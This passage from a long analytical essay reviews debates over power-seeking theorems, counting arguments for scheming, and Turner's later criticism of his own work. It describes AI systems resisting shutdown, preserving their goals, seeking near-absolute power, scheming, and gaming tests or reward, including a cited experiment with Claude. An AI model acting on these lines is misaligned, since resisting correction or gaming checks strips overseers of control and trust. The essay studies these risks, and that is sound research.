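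With suitable training settings, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, although the count also suggests that they should overfit more because they can represent more functions. Networks are still able to represent solutions that generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. In one demonstration, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while nearby networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly scored below 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

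This is a strong objection to counting functions equally. It also applies to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, where the random draw treats rewards in unvisited states much as the overfitting argument treats answers to new addition problems. But a network can generalise well and still learn a different pattern from the one its developers intended, as in goal misgeneralisation.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he gives more weight to a looser version of the argument. He reasoned that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless there is some reason to think that training avoids them. They answered that one could have said the same about overfitting. Carlsmith welcomed their criticism and said it would be very good news if the arguments for scheming turned out to be wrong, though he still saw experiments as the most promising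 source of evidence.

Belrose and Pope also reject the claim that training favours schemers because schemers can have simpler goals. They say it isn't clear which kind of simplicity matters. If "simple" means "short in a language that gives likely things short names", calling schemers simple is just calling them likely. In another parody of the argument, they say an overfitted network is simpler than one that generalises because it can give the same answer to every problem outside its training set.

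This second parody doesn't work when shorter descriptions get more weight. A program that memorises the 992 sums has to store about 14 bits for each one, or roughly 14,000 bits, plus some way of matching answers to problems. A program that adds numbers is far shorter, so the weighting strongly favours it. But a schemer doesn't need to memorise its good behaviour. If it understands its situation well enough, it can work out each time what its trainers want to see.

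### Counting programs, parameters and slots

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who thinks deceptive AI is a serious possibility, agreed that some people make the simplistic argument that Belrose and Pope attack, but said that it wasn't his. He thinks one should count algorithms rather than functions. For example, a computer could read an endless random string of bits and stop once it has a complete program. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, every string that begins with those bits produces addition. An arbitrary table of answers to all 100 million problems takes more than a billion bits, so a far smaller share of strings produces it. Counting strings equally therefore gives simple functions more weight, and it predicts that a learner will generalise.

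Someone asked Hubinger whether the argument from instrumental convergence to AI doom was also an unsound counting argument. He said that instrumental convergence provides meaningful evidence, and that a valid counting argument for it exists as long as one counts algorithms. He didn't do that count for shutdown in the exchange. If the count uses description length, the limit from Kraft's inequality applies, so one can't establish a majority from the number of ways to survive without also knowing which goals have short descriptions.

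Belrose said she would be shocked if networks' bias towards simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed in advance, whereas Kolmogorov complexity concerns programs of any length that can run for any amount of time. Hubinger answered that one can easily restrict the count to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he was also happy to count settings of the network's actual parameters. Researchers have measured which functions random parameter settings tend to produce in small networks. Identifying the settings that amount to a goal of avoiding shutdown is much harder, and Belrose questioned whether there is a fact about which algorithm a network implements.

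In a later comment on the essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. One can say that there are many possible goals, or that a program is short if it leaves the goal open. Suppose a program contains the instruction "pursue whatever goal is in this slot" and random bits fill the slot. If the instruction takes 50 bits and the slot holds 10, there are 1,024 complete programs of 60 bits each. Their combined weight is 1,024 × 2^−60, or 2^−50, the same as that of a single 50-bit program.

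If training produced an agent with a slot like this and left its contents to chance, the equal weights of the 2021 theorems would be about right for that agent. It therefore matters whether training would produce such a slot, and researchers disagree. John Wentworth thinks that something like it could emerge for the same reason that networks generalise, because one general search procedure can replace many separate rules. Belrose and Pope think it would be too inefficient, because a system that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current tasks, while a specialised network can take shortcuts.

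They add that even a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it in the way people fear. In their example, a hospital system asks a language model for N possible plans for an operation, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. As N grows, they expect it to find absurd plans that the scorer wrongly rates as low-risk, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital or hack the server it runs on, because such plans aren't the best match for the simple features the scorer learned from past cases. The example is persuasive for a scorer like this one, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can predict the real consequences of its plans and that training has rewarded for getting results.

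Byrnes qualified his own argument. He thought that counting would be negligible evidence of doom if other reasons ruled out scheming by systems that understand their situation. He also noted that honesty takes less computation than deception, since a deceptive system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. A weighting that penalises slow programs would therefore count against deception. This applies less to openly avoiding shutdown, which doesn't require a cover story.

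The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *Counting arguments in AI safety* compared it to Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are picked at random, 1/2 if a random point is picked along a radius and the chord is drawn through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is picked at random from the whole disk. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the chord is chosen, and the essay argues that the same is true of a "random" AI goal.

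A commenter objected that the choice hardly matters, because almost any reasonable way of setting up the space leaves only a tiny share for goals that are friendly to humans. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The commenter then suggested a more concrete space, all possible settings of the weights of an enormous language model, and argued that very few of the settings that produce a superintelligence would produce a friendly one.

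The author thought that giving simple goals more weight was a more reasonable place to start, and accepted that counting goals provides some evidence, which Belrose and Pope deny. But by the same reasoning, hardly any of the DNA sequences that could build an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs. Evolution still produces legs without trouble. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that reliably produces systems that don't kill us.

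## Philosophers' arguments about which goals are likely

Three philosophers have asked how much we can learn about what an AI system will do from the range of possible goals. Thorstad thinks we can learn very little from the power-seeking theorems. J. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney suppose for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and work out how it would behave. They reach different conclusions, partly because they mean different things by "random".

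### How much power an agent would want

Thorstad is responding to an argument by Carlsmith, which starts from the claim that people will soon be able to build powerful AI agents and ends with such agents permanently disempowering humanity. The argument depends on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. This is a stronger claim than that power is useful for most goals, or even that most agents would pursue some power. Agents could pursue some power without going that far, just as most people want to be paid but hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

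On his reading, the 2021 theorems instead support the claim that a system already pursuing a disastrous goal would probably resist shutdown. That is a reply to people who think we could simply turn such a system off, but it doesn't show that a system would have a disastrous goal. An agent could also seek POWER, in the theorems' sense, for a benign goal such as saving the whales.

This describes the gap fairly. But a system that prevents people from correcting it can do serious harm even if it has no goal of controlling humanity, because nobody can stop its other mistakes.

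Thorstad also points out that ordinary misalignment isn't enough for a catastrophe. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea has a goal its designers didn't want, but it threatens nobody. He describes two ways a system's values could be bad enough. It might give little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might give that harm substantial weight but value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh the harm. For example, suppose a system counts human disempowerment as a loss of one million and each theorem it proves as a gain of one. If taking over would let it prove more than a million extra theorems, it prefers to take over. Like us, this system counts theorems as good and disempowerment as bad, and its only error is in how much it values each.

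### Dreamland

Thorstad attacks the counting directly by replacing the single shutdown state in the eight-state example with a large network of states called Dreamland. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem that implied most goals favour avoiding shutdown then implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland.

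Thorstad gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a very patient agent can stay in any of the four spots in the two rooms or in a single shutdown state, and each of these five places has its own independent reward. The shutdown state is the best of the five with probability 1/5. If Dreamland's 996 states replace the single shutdown state, the best place is in Dreamland with probability 996/1,000.

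Defenders of the theorem can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then teaching agents about Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar these states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this second answer, but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If an agent would treat a thousand dream states much like one shutdown state, the number of states is weak evidence about whether it will accept shutdown.

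The second answer weakens the defenders' case less than Thorstad suggests. An agent that cares about the outside world has a reason to treat all of Dreamland alike, since nothing there affects the outside world, but no such reason to treat the rooms alike. For goals of this kind, there are again only five places to compare, and Dreamland ranks first one time in five.

But defenders now have to say which kind of goal agents have. Suppose that a share q of goals give every dream state its own value, while the rest give Dreamland a single value. The probability that Dreamland is best is then 0.996q + 0.2(1 − q), which is more than one half when q is above about 0.38. We can't find q by counting states, because it depends on which differences between states affect how a trained system values them.

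### Helping or robbing an old lady

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permuted ones. One could reply that an agent whose values lead it to accept shutdown could easily have ended up with a permuted version of them. If so, we should expect many agents trained in similar ways to avoid shutdown.

He tests this idea on himself with a choice between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her. But he doesn't find it plausible that he could easily have had the swapped values, even with different parents, genes and upbringing.

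If he could also blackmail her, valued at −150, or murder her, valued at −500, there would be 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options, and 18 of them would favour a crime. The share that favours a crime rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same is true of a superintelligence, which could reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even with imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data.

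The example is a good objection to treating all permutations as equally likely. It is less convincing as a guide to AI systems, because most people have had a lot of practice at not robbing others. A closer comparison is between two employees, one who is honest and one who is honest only when a manager might check. If managers check every day for ten years, the two will have identical records, but only the second will start stealing when the checks stop.

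Training may leave a system's goals undetermined in the same way, especially in situations that developers can't safely rehearse. This worry requires only that some bad set of values fits the record as well as the honest employee's values do, even if it isn't a permutation of them.

Thorstad accepts that learned goals can generalise badly. In one experiment he cites, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to collect keys for their own sake. In another, an agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful caused deforestation elsewhere. But he says many of these examples depend on very simple systems, and that the range of likely mistakes narrows as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments.

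To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

This shows the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described one. It is weak evidence about what a system would do, since the dishonest employee could also explain why stealing is wrong. In a 2024 paper, Thorstad himself separates moral understanding from moral motivation. He grants that someone could argue that superintelligent agents will know what is wrong and not be moved by it, but says anyone who holds this view would have to argue for it rather than assume it.

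Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't show that trained AI systems will seek power. They assume almost nothing about what designers do, so in his view they show at most that designers should use some judgment. The example of the two employees doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves open how many employees are of each kind. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption of a random draw would supply a number, but Thorstad disputes that assumption. His objections remove one reason to be confident that AI systems will seek power, but they give little reason to be confident that they won't.

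### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow concedes more to the other side. He thinks one could reasonably doubt that an intelligent system must have desires at all, and could also expect a system trained for a task to want to do that task rather than something else. He sets both points aside and imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random.

A "world" in his model is a complete way that things could turn out, and D(W) measures how much Sia desires world W. Sia chooses the act A with the highest expected utility,

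EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if Sia does A, and the sum covers all worlds. Gallow puts three constraints on our probabilities for Sia's desires:

1. The expected value of D(W) is the same for every world.
2. D(W) is as likely to be above that value by any given amount as it is to be below it by the same amount.
3. Learning how much Sia desires some worlds tells us nothing about how much it desires the others.

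For some results, he also assumes that D(W) follows the same normal distribution (bell curve) for every world. He describes worlds in enough detail that two different acts never lead to the same one. A coarser description would leave out, for example, the possibility that Sia would rather keep calculating the digits of π than stop to get rid of humanity.

So for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, though, some can be more likely than others to be the best. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

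A simple decision gives the same figures. Act A leads to one world for certain, act B to one of two equally likely worlds, and act C to one of four. A's expected utility is a single random draw, B's is the average of two draws, and C's is the average of four. Averages of more draws vary less, so A is the act most likely to be best and also the most likely to be worst.

Gallow describes this as a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias can't be very strong. Sia prefers A to any particular alternative only half the time, so A can't be the best act more than half the time. Gallow also proves that with n acts, Sia chooses each one with probability at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

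Biases can be much larger when Sia makes several choices in a row. In a game Gallow uses, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and each has the same distribution of value, Sia should wait on the first day unless the first prize is the best, so the probability that it waits is 80%. With 100 prizes, the probability is 99%. Gallow finds that, other things equal, Sia favours choices that allow more choices later.

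He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can choose between two worlds, "a with the old desires" and "b with the old desires". If it changes them, it gets "a with the new desires". Sia can reach two of the three worlds only by keeping its desires, so if its desires for each world are drawn from identical distributions, it keeps them with probability 2/3.

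Gallow claims only that the probability is above one half in this decision, though he expects something similar in many other decisions. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

None of this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing is the only way to get more choices, so most of Sia's possible plans start with roulette. With a limit of ten rounds, ten of the eleven plans do. If Sia plans to play every round, it has only a 16% chance of surviving.

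Gallow also thinks it isn't clear that Sia would want to get rid of humanity. Other agents create many of the decisions an agent faces, so a future without people might offer Sia fewer choices, and people's response to an attack would be hard to predict. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

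He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false.

### Whole plans and first moves

Readers of an earlier draft, Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, found two weaknesses in the model. One reader described a world in which an agent can improve its technology or gather resources early and use them later, and expected agents with most random goals to do so. Gallow replied that such plans may be more numerous, which favours them, but also leave more to chance, which doesn't. He had no idea which effect would be larger. He was confident only that, for any two complete plans, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second.

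The reader answered that instrumental convergence is about what the best plans have in common, not about how two complete plans compare. Any two plans could be equally attractive on average even if nearly all the best plans began by improving technology. The reader also proposed removing both of Gallow's effects from the example by making everything predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same.

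In a small example, Sia starts at 0 and makes six moves, each adding or subtracting 1. On the first move only, Sia can choose an upgrade instead, which makes each of the five remaining moves add or subtract 10.

| What Sia's random goal is about | Probability of buying the upgrade |
|---|---|
| Each sequence of moves, valued independently | 33% |
| Each final number, valued independently | 46% |
| Ending as close as possible to a random target between −60 and 60 | 87% |
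| Ending as high as possible, or as low as possible | 100% |

The first row is closest to Gallow's assumptions. Of the 96 possible sequences of moves, 32 begin with the upgrade, so the upgrade is no more common than either of the other opening moves. In the second row, Sia can reach six final numbers with the upgrade and seven without it.

The upgrade becomes attractive when goals treat similar outcomes alike, because greater reach is then useful for most goals. Another reader objected to Gallow's third constraint on these grounds, arguing that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. This seems right for most goals that people discuss, such as having more of something, and it makes technology and resources look much more useful than they do in Gallow's model. However, it is a claim about what goals are like, and it doesn't follow from ignorance about them.

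### Tarsney's definitions of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption of independence. In his model, an agent chooses between positions, each of which lets it bring about a certain set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes does not change how probable a utility function is, the distribution does not rule out any region of possible utility functions, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

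A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent, given a choice between two ranked positions, is at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution that meets the three demands. Tarsney then considers four ways to define a more powerful position.

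| Definition | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that the weaker position offers, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | Lotteries that extend beyond the weaker position's in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling outcomes | Strict |

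To illustrate interiority, suppose there are three prizes. In the weaker position, an agent can give any one prize a 40% chance and the others 30% each. In the stronger position, it can give any one prize a 60% chance and the others 20% each. The stronger position is better whatever the agent wants, unless it values all three prizes equally.

Gallow objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is trivially useful, as free birthday candles are. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they also bear on the risks an agent will take. Suppose the agent in the example values one prize at 1 and everything else at 0. The stronger position is then worth 0.6 and the weaker one 0.4, so the agent would accept up to a one-in-three chance of ending up with nothing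 to reach the stronger position.

Tarsney also thinks the definitions cover several of the means on Bostrom's list. Because a destroyed agent can't affect anything, a surviving agent can usually get the same result by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information never removes an option, because an agent can ignore it.

But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and then the definitions may not rank the options. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can be convergent under his assumptions. To see why, suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

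If an agent finds only one outcome bad, ruling it out gives an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 for boosting another outcome. If it finds only one outcome good, boosting that outcome gives 1/2, compared with 1/3 for ruling out another. If the four utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the two positions are equally likely to be better. So which position gives more useful power depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

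### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an expected utility maximiser, however easy or hard it is to please, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. He therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining overwhelming power than about agents in a world like ours, where seeking power carries large risks and even the most powerful people have limited control.

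He leaves open how often a random agent would gamble on absolute power, but a rough calculation supports him. Suppose there are so many possible outcomes that the agent's favourite is worth about 1. The agent can accept a status quo worth s or try to gain absolute power. The attempt succeeds with probability q and otherwise leads to an outcome worth f, so the agent makes it if q + (1 − q)f is greater than s. The table gives the probability that the agent makes the attempt under different assumptions about s and f. In the first two columns of probabilities, s is uniform between 0 and 1.

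| Chance of success | Failure leads to a random outcome (f uniform from 0 to 1) | Failure leads to the worst outcome (f = 0) | Failure leads to the worst outcome, s uniform from 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

When success is nearly certain, the agent usually tries for power in all three cases. When success is unlikely, whether it tries depends almost entirely on what we assume about its goals. Even with a 99% chance of success, an agent that values the status quo at more than 0.99 would not try if failure led to the worst outcome. Training that made a system very content with human control would therefore still prevent it from seeking power, but the system would have to be more content as its chances of success improved.

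Power in Tarsney's sense needn't come at anyone's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. He expects one agent's power to come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. He also says that he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random. But he thinks a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so a theorem could matter without showing that a large majority of goals lead to power-seeking.

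### How far the conclusions depend on the measure

Some of Tarsney's results don't require a measure over goals. If one position extends another in every direction, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers the first, regardless of how the agent was trained. This result is limited because its condition rarely holds. The condition never holds when worlds are as detailed as Gallow's, because "getting the prize after seizing power" and "getting the prize without seizing power" are then different outcomes, and no position offers both once the agent has made its choice.

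Only the definitions that allow relabelling can then apply, and they rely on symmetry. Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake, and suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it. Developers who train a system to stay within its authority are trying to break that symmetry.

Gallow's conclusions depend more heavily on his measure. The upgrade example goes from no bias to near-certainty when goals about whole sequences of moves are replaced with goals about how far one gets. His results are a good answer to the view that ignorance alone makes catastrophe the default, but a poor guide to agents that care about broad features of the world. When readers objected, he said he had picked the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked what a better one would be.

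One reader answered that the only non-arbitrary measure over goals is the one that actual training produces, and that it is far from obvious that this measure favours dangerous goals. Thorstad's argument does not require a measure over permutations, but it does require that decent values carry over from training to new situations, so it also depends on what training produces. Gallow ends his paper by calling for empirical work on which desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

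## How the theorems' authors now judge them

Turner led the work on both the 2021 and 2022 theorems and has since become one of their harshest critics. His objections concern what training does to a network, not the correctness of the proofs.

Turner heard one of these objections early, before he had extended his results beyond optimal agents. The AI researcher Richard Ngo told him that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The optimal policy for a human would probably include being born with a vast amount of knowledge, which tells us nothing about how people behave. Ngo added that the goals a network might learn are very different from the reward functions developers might train it on. Gradient descent might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes.

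Turner replied that we can often predict what a strong player won't do. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if most goals are easier to achieve when the agent stays on, a capable agent should notice this even if it isn't optimal. This is a fair answer to Ngo's complaint about optimality. But the prediction about Kasparov depends on knowing that he wants to win, and Ngo also complained that we don't know what goals a trained network has.

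In a September 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Turner called objective maximisation an unnatural way to get the properties we want from a very powerful AI agent, and gave the 2021 paper as his reason. An objective maximiser picks whichever achievable outcome scores best under the rule it was given. Turner was using the theorems to warn against one way of designing AI, which requires no claim about what existing training methods produce.

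### What reward does during training

In 2022, Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target*, the source of much of his later criticism of his own work. It concerns policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning methods that developers often use for RLHF. In the simplest version, the network takes an action a in a situation s, a total reward G follows, and the training program changes the network's parameters θ by

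Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) points in the direction that raises this probability fastest. The step size α is a small constant. A positive reward G affects only how far the parameters move in that direction. Many current methods replace G with the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected and can be negative.

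For example, suppose a robot has two adjustable weights, one that counts when it sees trash and one that counts when it sees a blue wall. It grabs with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the sum of the weights that count. Both weights start at 0, so it grabs half the time. It then grabs some trash in a blue room and gets a reward of 1. With α at 1, both weights rise to 0.5, so the robot will now grab 73% of the time in that situation and 62% of the time when it sees only trash or only a blue wall. A third weight that counted only when the robot was thinking about reward would still be 0 if the robot had no such thoughts when it grabbed the trash.

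Reward therefore strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and these need not include any thought of reward. Turner compares this to buying pizza with friends, where the pleasure of the first bite reinforces thoughts such as "the shop is nearby" and "take out my wallet". It would reinforce a desire for reward if you had bought the pizza because you expected it to be rewarding, but most people don't have reward in mind when they buy pizza.

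Turner then imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The robot later works out what the button does. If it cares about putting trash in the can, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because that would train it to want button presses, and it would then put away less trash. He expects the same reasoning to hold for most goals a system might have.

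Turner argues that trained systems need not end up maximising reward, even though some learning algorithms provably converge to the optimal policy. The proofs need conditions that don't hold in the real world. An algorithm that met them would eventually send you to the other side of the world to take drugs, if that were rewarding enough. But it would have to try every action at least once, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself, so nobody could train one that way. This is also a reason to doubt that optimal policies are a good model of trained ones.

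Another objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner accepts this, but says it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only red object is where the agent earns reward, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about food, friends and children.

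### Whether systems might pursue reward anyway

Turner's answer about selection is weaker when the things that accompany reward don't always occur together in training. Suppose a coding model usually earns reward for a correct program, but in one task out of twenty it can earn reward only with a wrong program that fools the tests. A habit of satisfying the tests earns reward in both cases, so over many updates training will tend to strengthen it more than a habit of writing correct programs. The model has then learned to pursue something very close to reward, even if it doesn't care about the reward itself.

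Ngo had changed his view in a similar way, but he thought Turner stated the case far too strongly and overestimated how many people were making the mistake. Another reader pointed out that if an agent plans by searching for actions that score well on a reward function, reward does seem to be its target. Turner accepts this for AIXI, which he thinks would kill everyone and then give itself maximal reward forever. He doesn't think real training methods tend towards anything like AIXI.

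A blunter critic said that language models do optimise reward, and that this is why they cheat on tasks. In a later defence of the essay, Turner distinguishes between finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answer to each test into a program, and trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He says nearly all observed cheating is of the first kind. In an Anthropic experiment he cites, researchers gradually nudged Claude towards modifying its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

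That supports his claim about the literal reward signal. Whether a system wants reward or wants to pass its tests by any available means matters less for power-seeking, because either goal could give it much the same reasons to avoid interruption.

In 2025, Turner gave up one of the essay's arguments, that training would shape a system's other priorities first because the system would know nothing about reward early on. Language models learn about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, from text before reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model might imitate the stereotype that clever AI systems always want reward.

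He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that pursues reward for its own sake. To prove him wrong, a system trained without instructions to maximise reward would have to choose a higher reward signal over task completion more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task. It would also have to try to influence the signal, for example by tampering with the reward function.

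### What the argument does to the theorems

Turner's essay does not affect the mathematics of either paper. The 2021 proofs apply to any function over states that the agent's choices maximise, wherever it came from. The error is in assuming that this function is the training reward. If systems did maximise their training reward, we would know their goal and could work out which actions would best achieve it, without counting the other goals they might have had.

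The objection applies less to the 2022 theorem, because that theorem treats the reward as an input to training. If the robot in the example had been rewarded for grabbing glass, the same formula would have strengthened a different weight. Retargetability requires this kind of change, but the theorem also requires that swapping rewards can redirect the system's long-term results.

The essay even relies on instrumental convergence. Turner says that a system would refuse to press its own reward button because, for most goals, changing the goal would make it harder to achieve. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that such a system would probably want control of the button to protect its values, and called this convergent power-seeking. So one can accept all of Turner's claims about reward and still expect a capable system with goals to resist correction.

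The essay does change which goals one should expect. They will probably be tied to things that accompanied reward, and training strengthens those goals through the choices a system makes. If a robot loses a day's reward whenever it falls down the stairs, it will learn to avoid stairs. But if nobody asks it to stop during training, it will never have chosen whether to accept shutdown, and its response to a later request will depend on habits it learned for other reasons. Neither this rule nor the theorems can predict which habits will determine that response.

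### Disclaimers and regret

Turner and Tadepalli added a disclaimer to their paper, which appears as a footnote in the October 2022 version. They admit to using "reward function" loosely, as if it described a trained agent's goals, and cite the essay for the view that reward changes how a network generalises without ensuring that it will pursue reward in new situations. In the paper's conclusion, they make the bolder claim that their theory suggests sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will produce agents that tend to seek power over the world.

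Turner says he also updated the 2021 paper with disclaimers about the essay. But the essay does not appear in the main text or references of the January 2023 version, where Turner and colleagues still discuss "which reward function an agent will optimize". Someone who reads only the paper could easily miss the distinction that Turner now considers essential.

He expressed regret most strongly in 2023, in an exchange with Krakovna about her shutdown theorem. He told her that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent researching power-seeking and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers. He blamed himself for using language that made readers worse at reasoning about realistic trained systems. He later listed "optimal" and "power-seeking" on his website among terms that can distort people's thinking about AI.

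In March 2024, Turner published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an edited version of a memo for a retreat. He criticises Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for claiming that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. He writes that because of this idea, he "personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". In a footnote, he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites both papers.

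The footnote makes a different complaint from the 2022 essay. If training picked a system's goals at random, counting possible goals would be informative even if those goals were unrelated to the training reward. Turner calls the counts irrelevant because, as Belrose and Pope also argue, training doesn't sample evenly from everything consistent with the data. This is a good reason not to infer a probability from the theorems. But "irrelevant" is too strong if the question is how a mistake in a reward could change what a system does, since rearranging rewards is one way to study that.

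Turner limits his optimism in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* to models that go through pretraining and light RLHF, and excludes systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. He still worries that people will turn models into agents and give them large projects, that competition will push companies to automate economic decisions, that governments will misuse AI, and that power and wealth will end up with opaque automated systems and their owners. He would continue testing models for scheming and thinks it reasonable to require specific countermeasures if anyone observes autonomous power-seeking.

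A commenter asked Turner about a powerful model trained on outcomes in rich environments for a very long time, until it learned to pursue outcomes in many kinds of situations. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. "You train for agency, you might well get agency", he wrote, and that agency might be broad in scope, though it wasn't obvious to him that this would lead to disaster by default. His rejection of the counting arguments therefore gives little reassurance about systems trained in this way. By September 2024, he was less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning AI, and most of the risk he still saw came from misuse.

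### What Turner still accepts

Turner thinks more highly of the 2022 paper than of the 2021 one. In his view, both make the mistake of treating reward as the goal, but the 2021 paper does so very strongly, while the 2022 paper does so less and has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes. He still finds the theory beautiful, and he has said that he is proud of the 2021 paper and thinks it well written within its scope. That praise is hard to reconcile with his wish to retract the paper, unless one separates the quality of the mathematics from its effect on readers.

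He later added a note to his old exchange with Ngo, saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that not listening had been a serious error that made his own work much less useful. But he said the theorems were still useful for a narrower purpose, understanding the utilities inside an agent's own planning.

For example, suppose a household robot uses a model of the world to predict what each of several plans would lead to, scores each predicted outcome, and carries out the plan with the best score. The scores are part of the robot, so it doesn't matter whether they resemble the training reward. Turner had already generalised his results to fit this case, requiring only that an agent compare finitely many lotteries over outcomes and maximise expected utility. The robot doesn't need to see the whole state of its environment, and it only needs to find the best of the plans it considered,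 not the best possible policy.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that highly capable trained agents may work like this, and that different training rewards would give them different internal goals. They compare changing the training reward to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities.

This applies the theorems to a more suitable object, but it doesn't establish how likely each set of scores is. What the robot scores also matters, because Turner himself finds no general tendency to keep options open if utilities can depend on every action the agent takes as well as what it observes. A network that mostly runs on habits triggered by its surroundings may have no such scores to permute.

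### The other authors

Turner wrote his essays and website notes alone, so his co-authors may not share his change of view. Tadepalli shares responsibility for the 2022 paper's disclaimer, but also for the forecast in its conclusion.

Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, argued in his 2023 essay *Definitions of "objective" should be Probable and Predictive* that a definition of an AI system's objective should meet two conditions. It is probable if there is a good argument that the systems we build will have an objective in that sense. It is predictive if we can predict important parts of a system's behaviour in new situations from knowing that it has such an objective and how it behaved on some training data.

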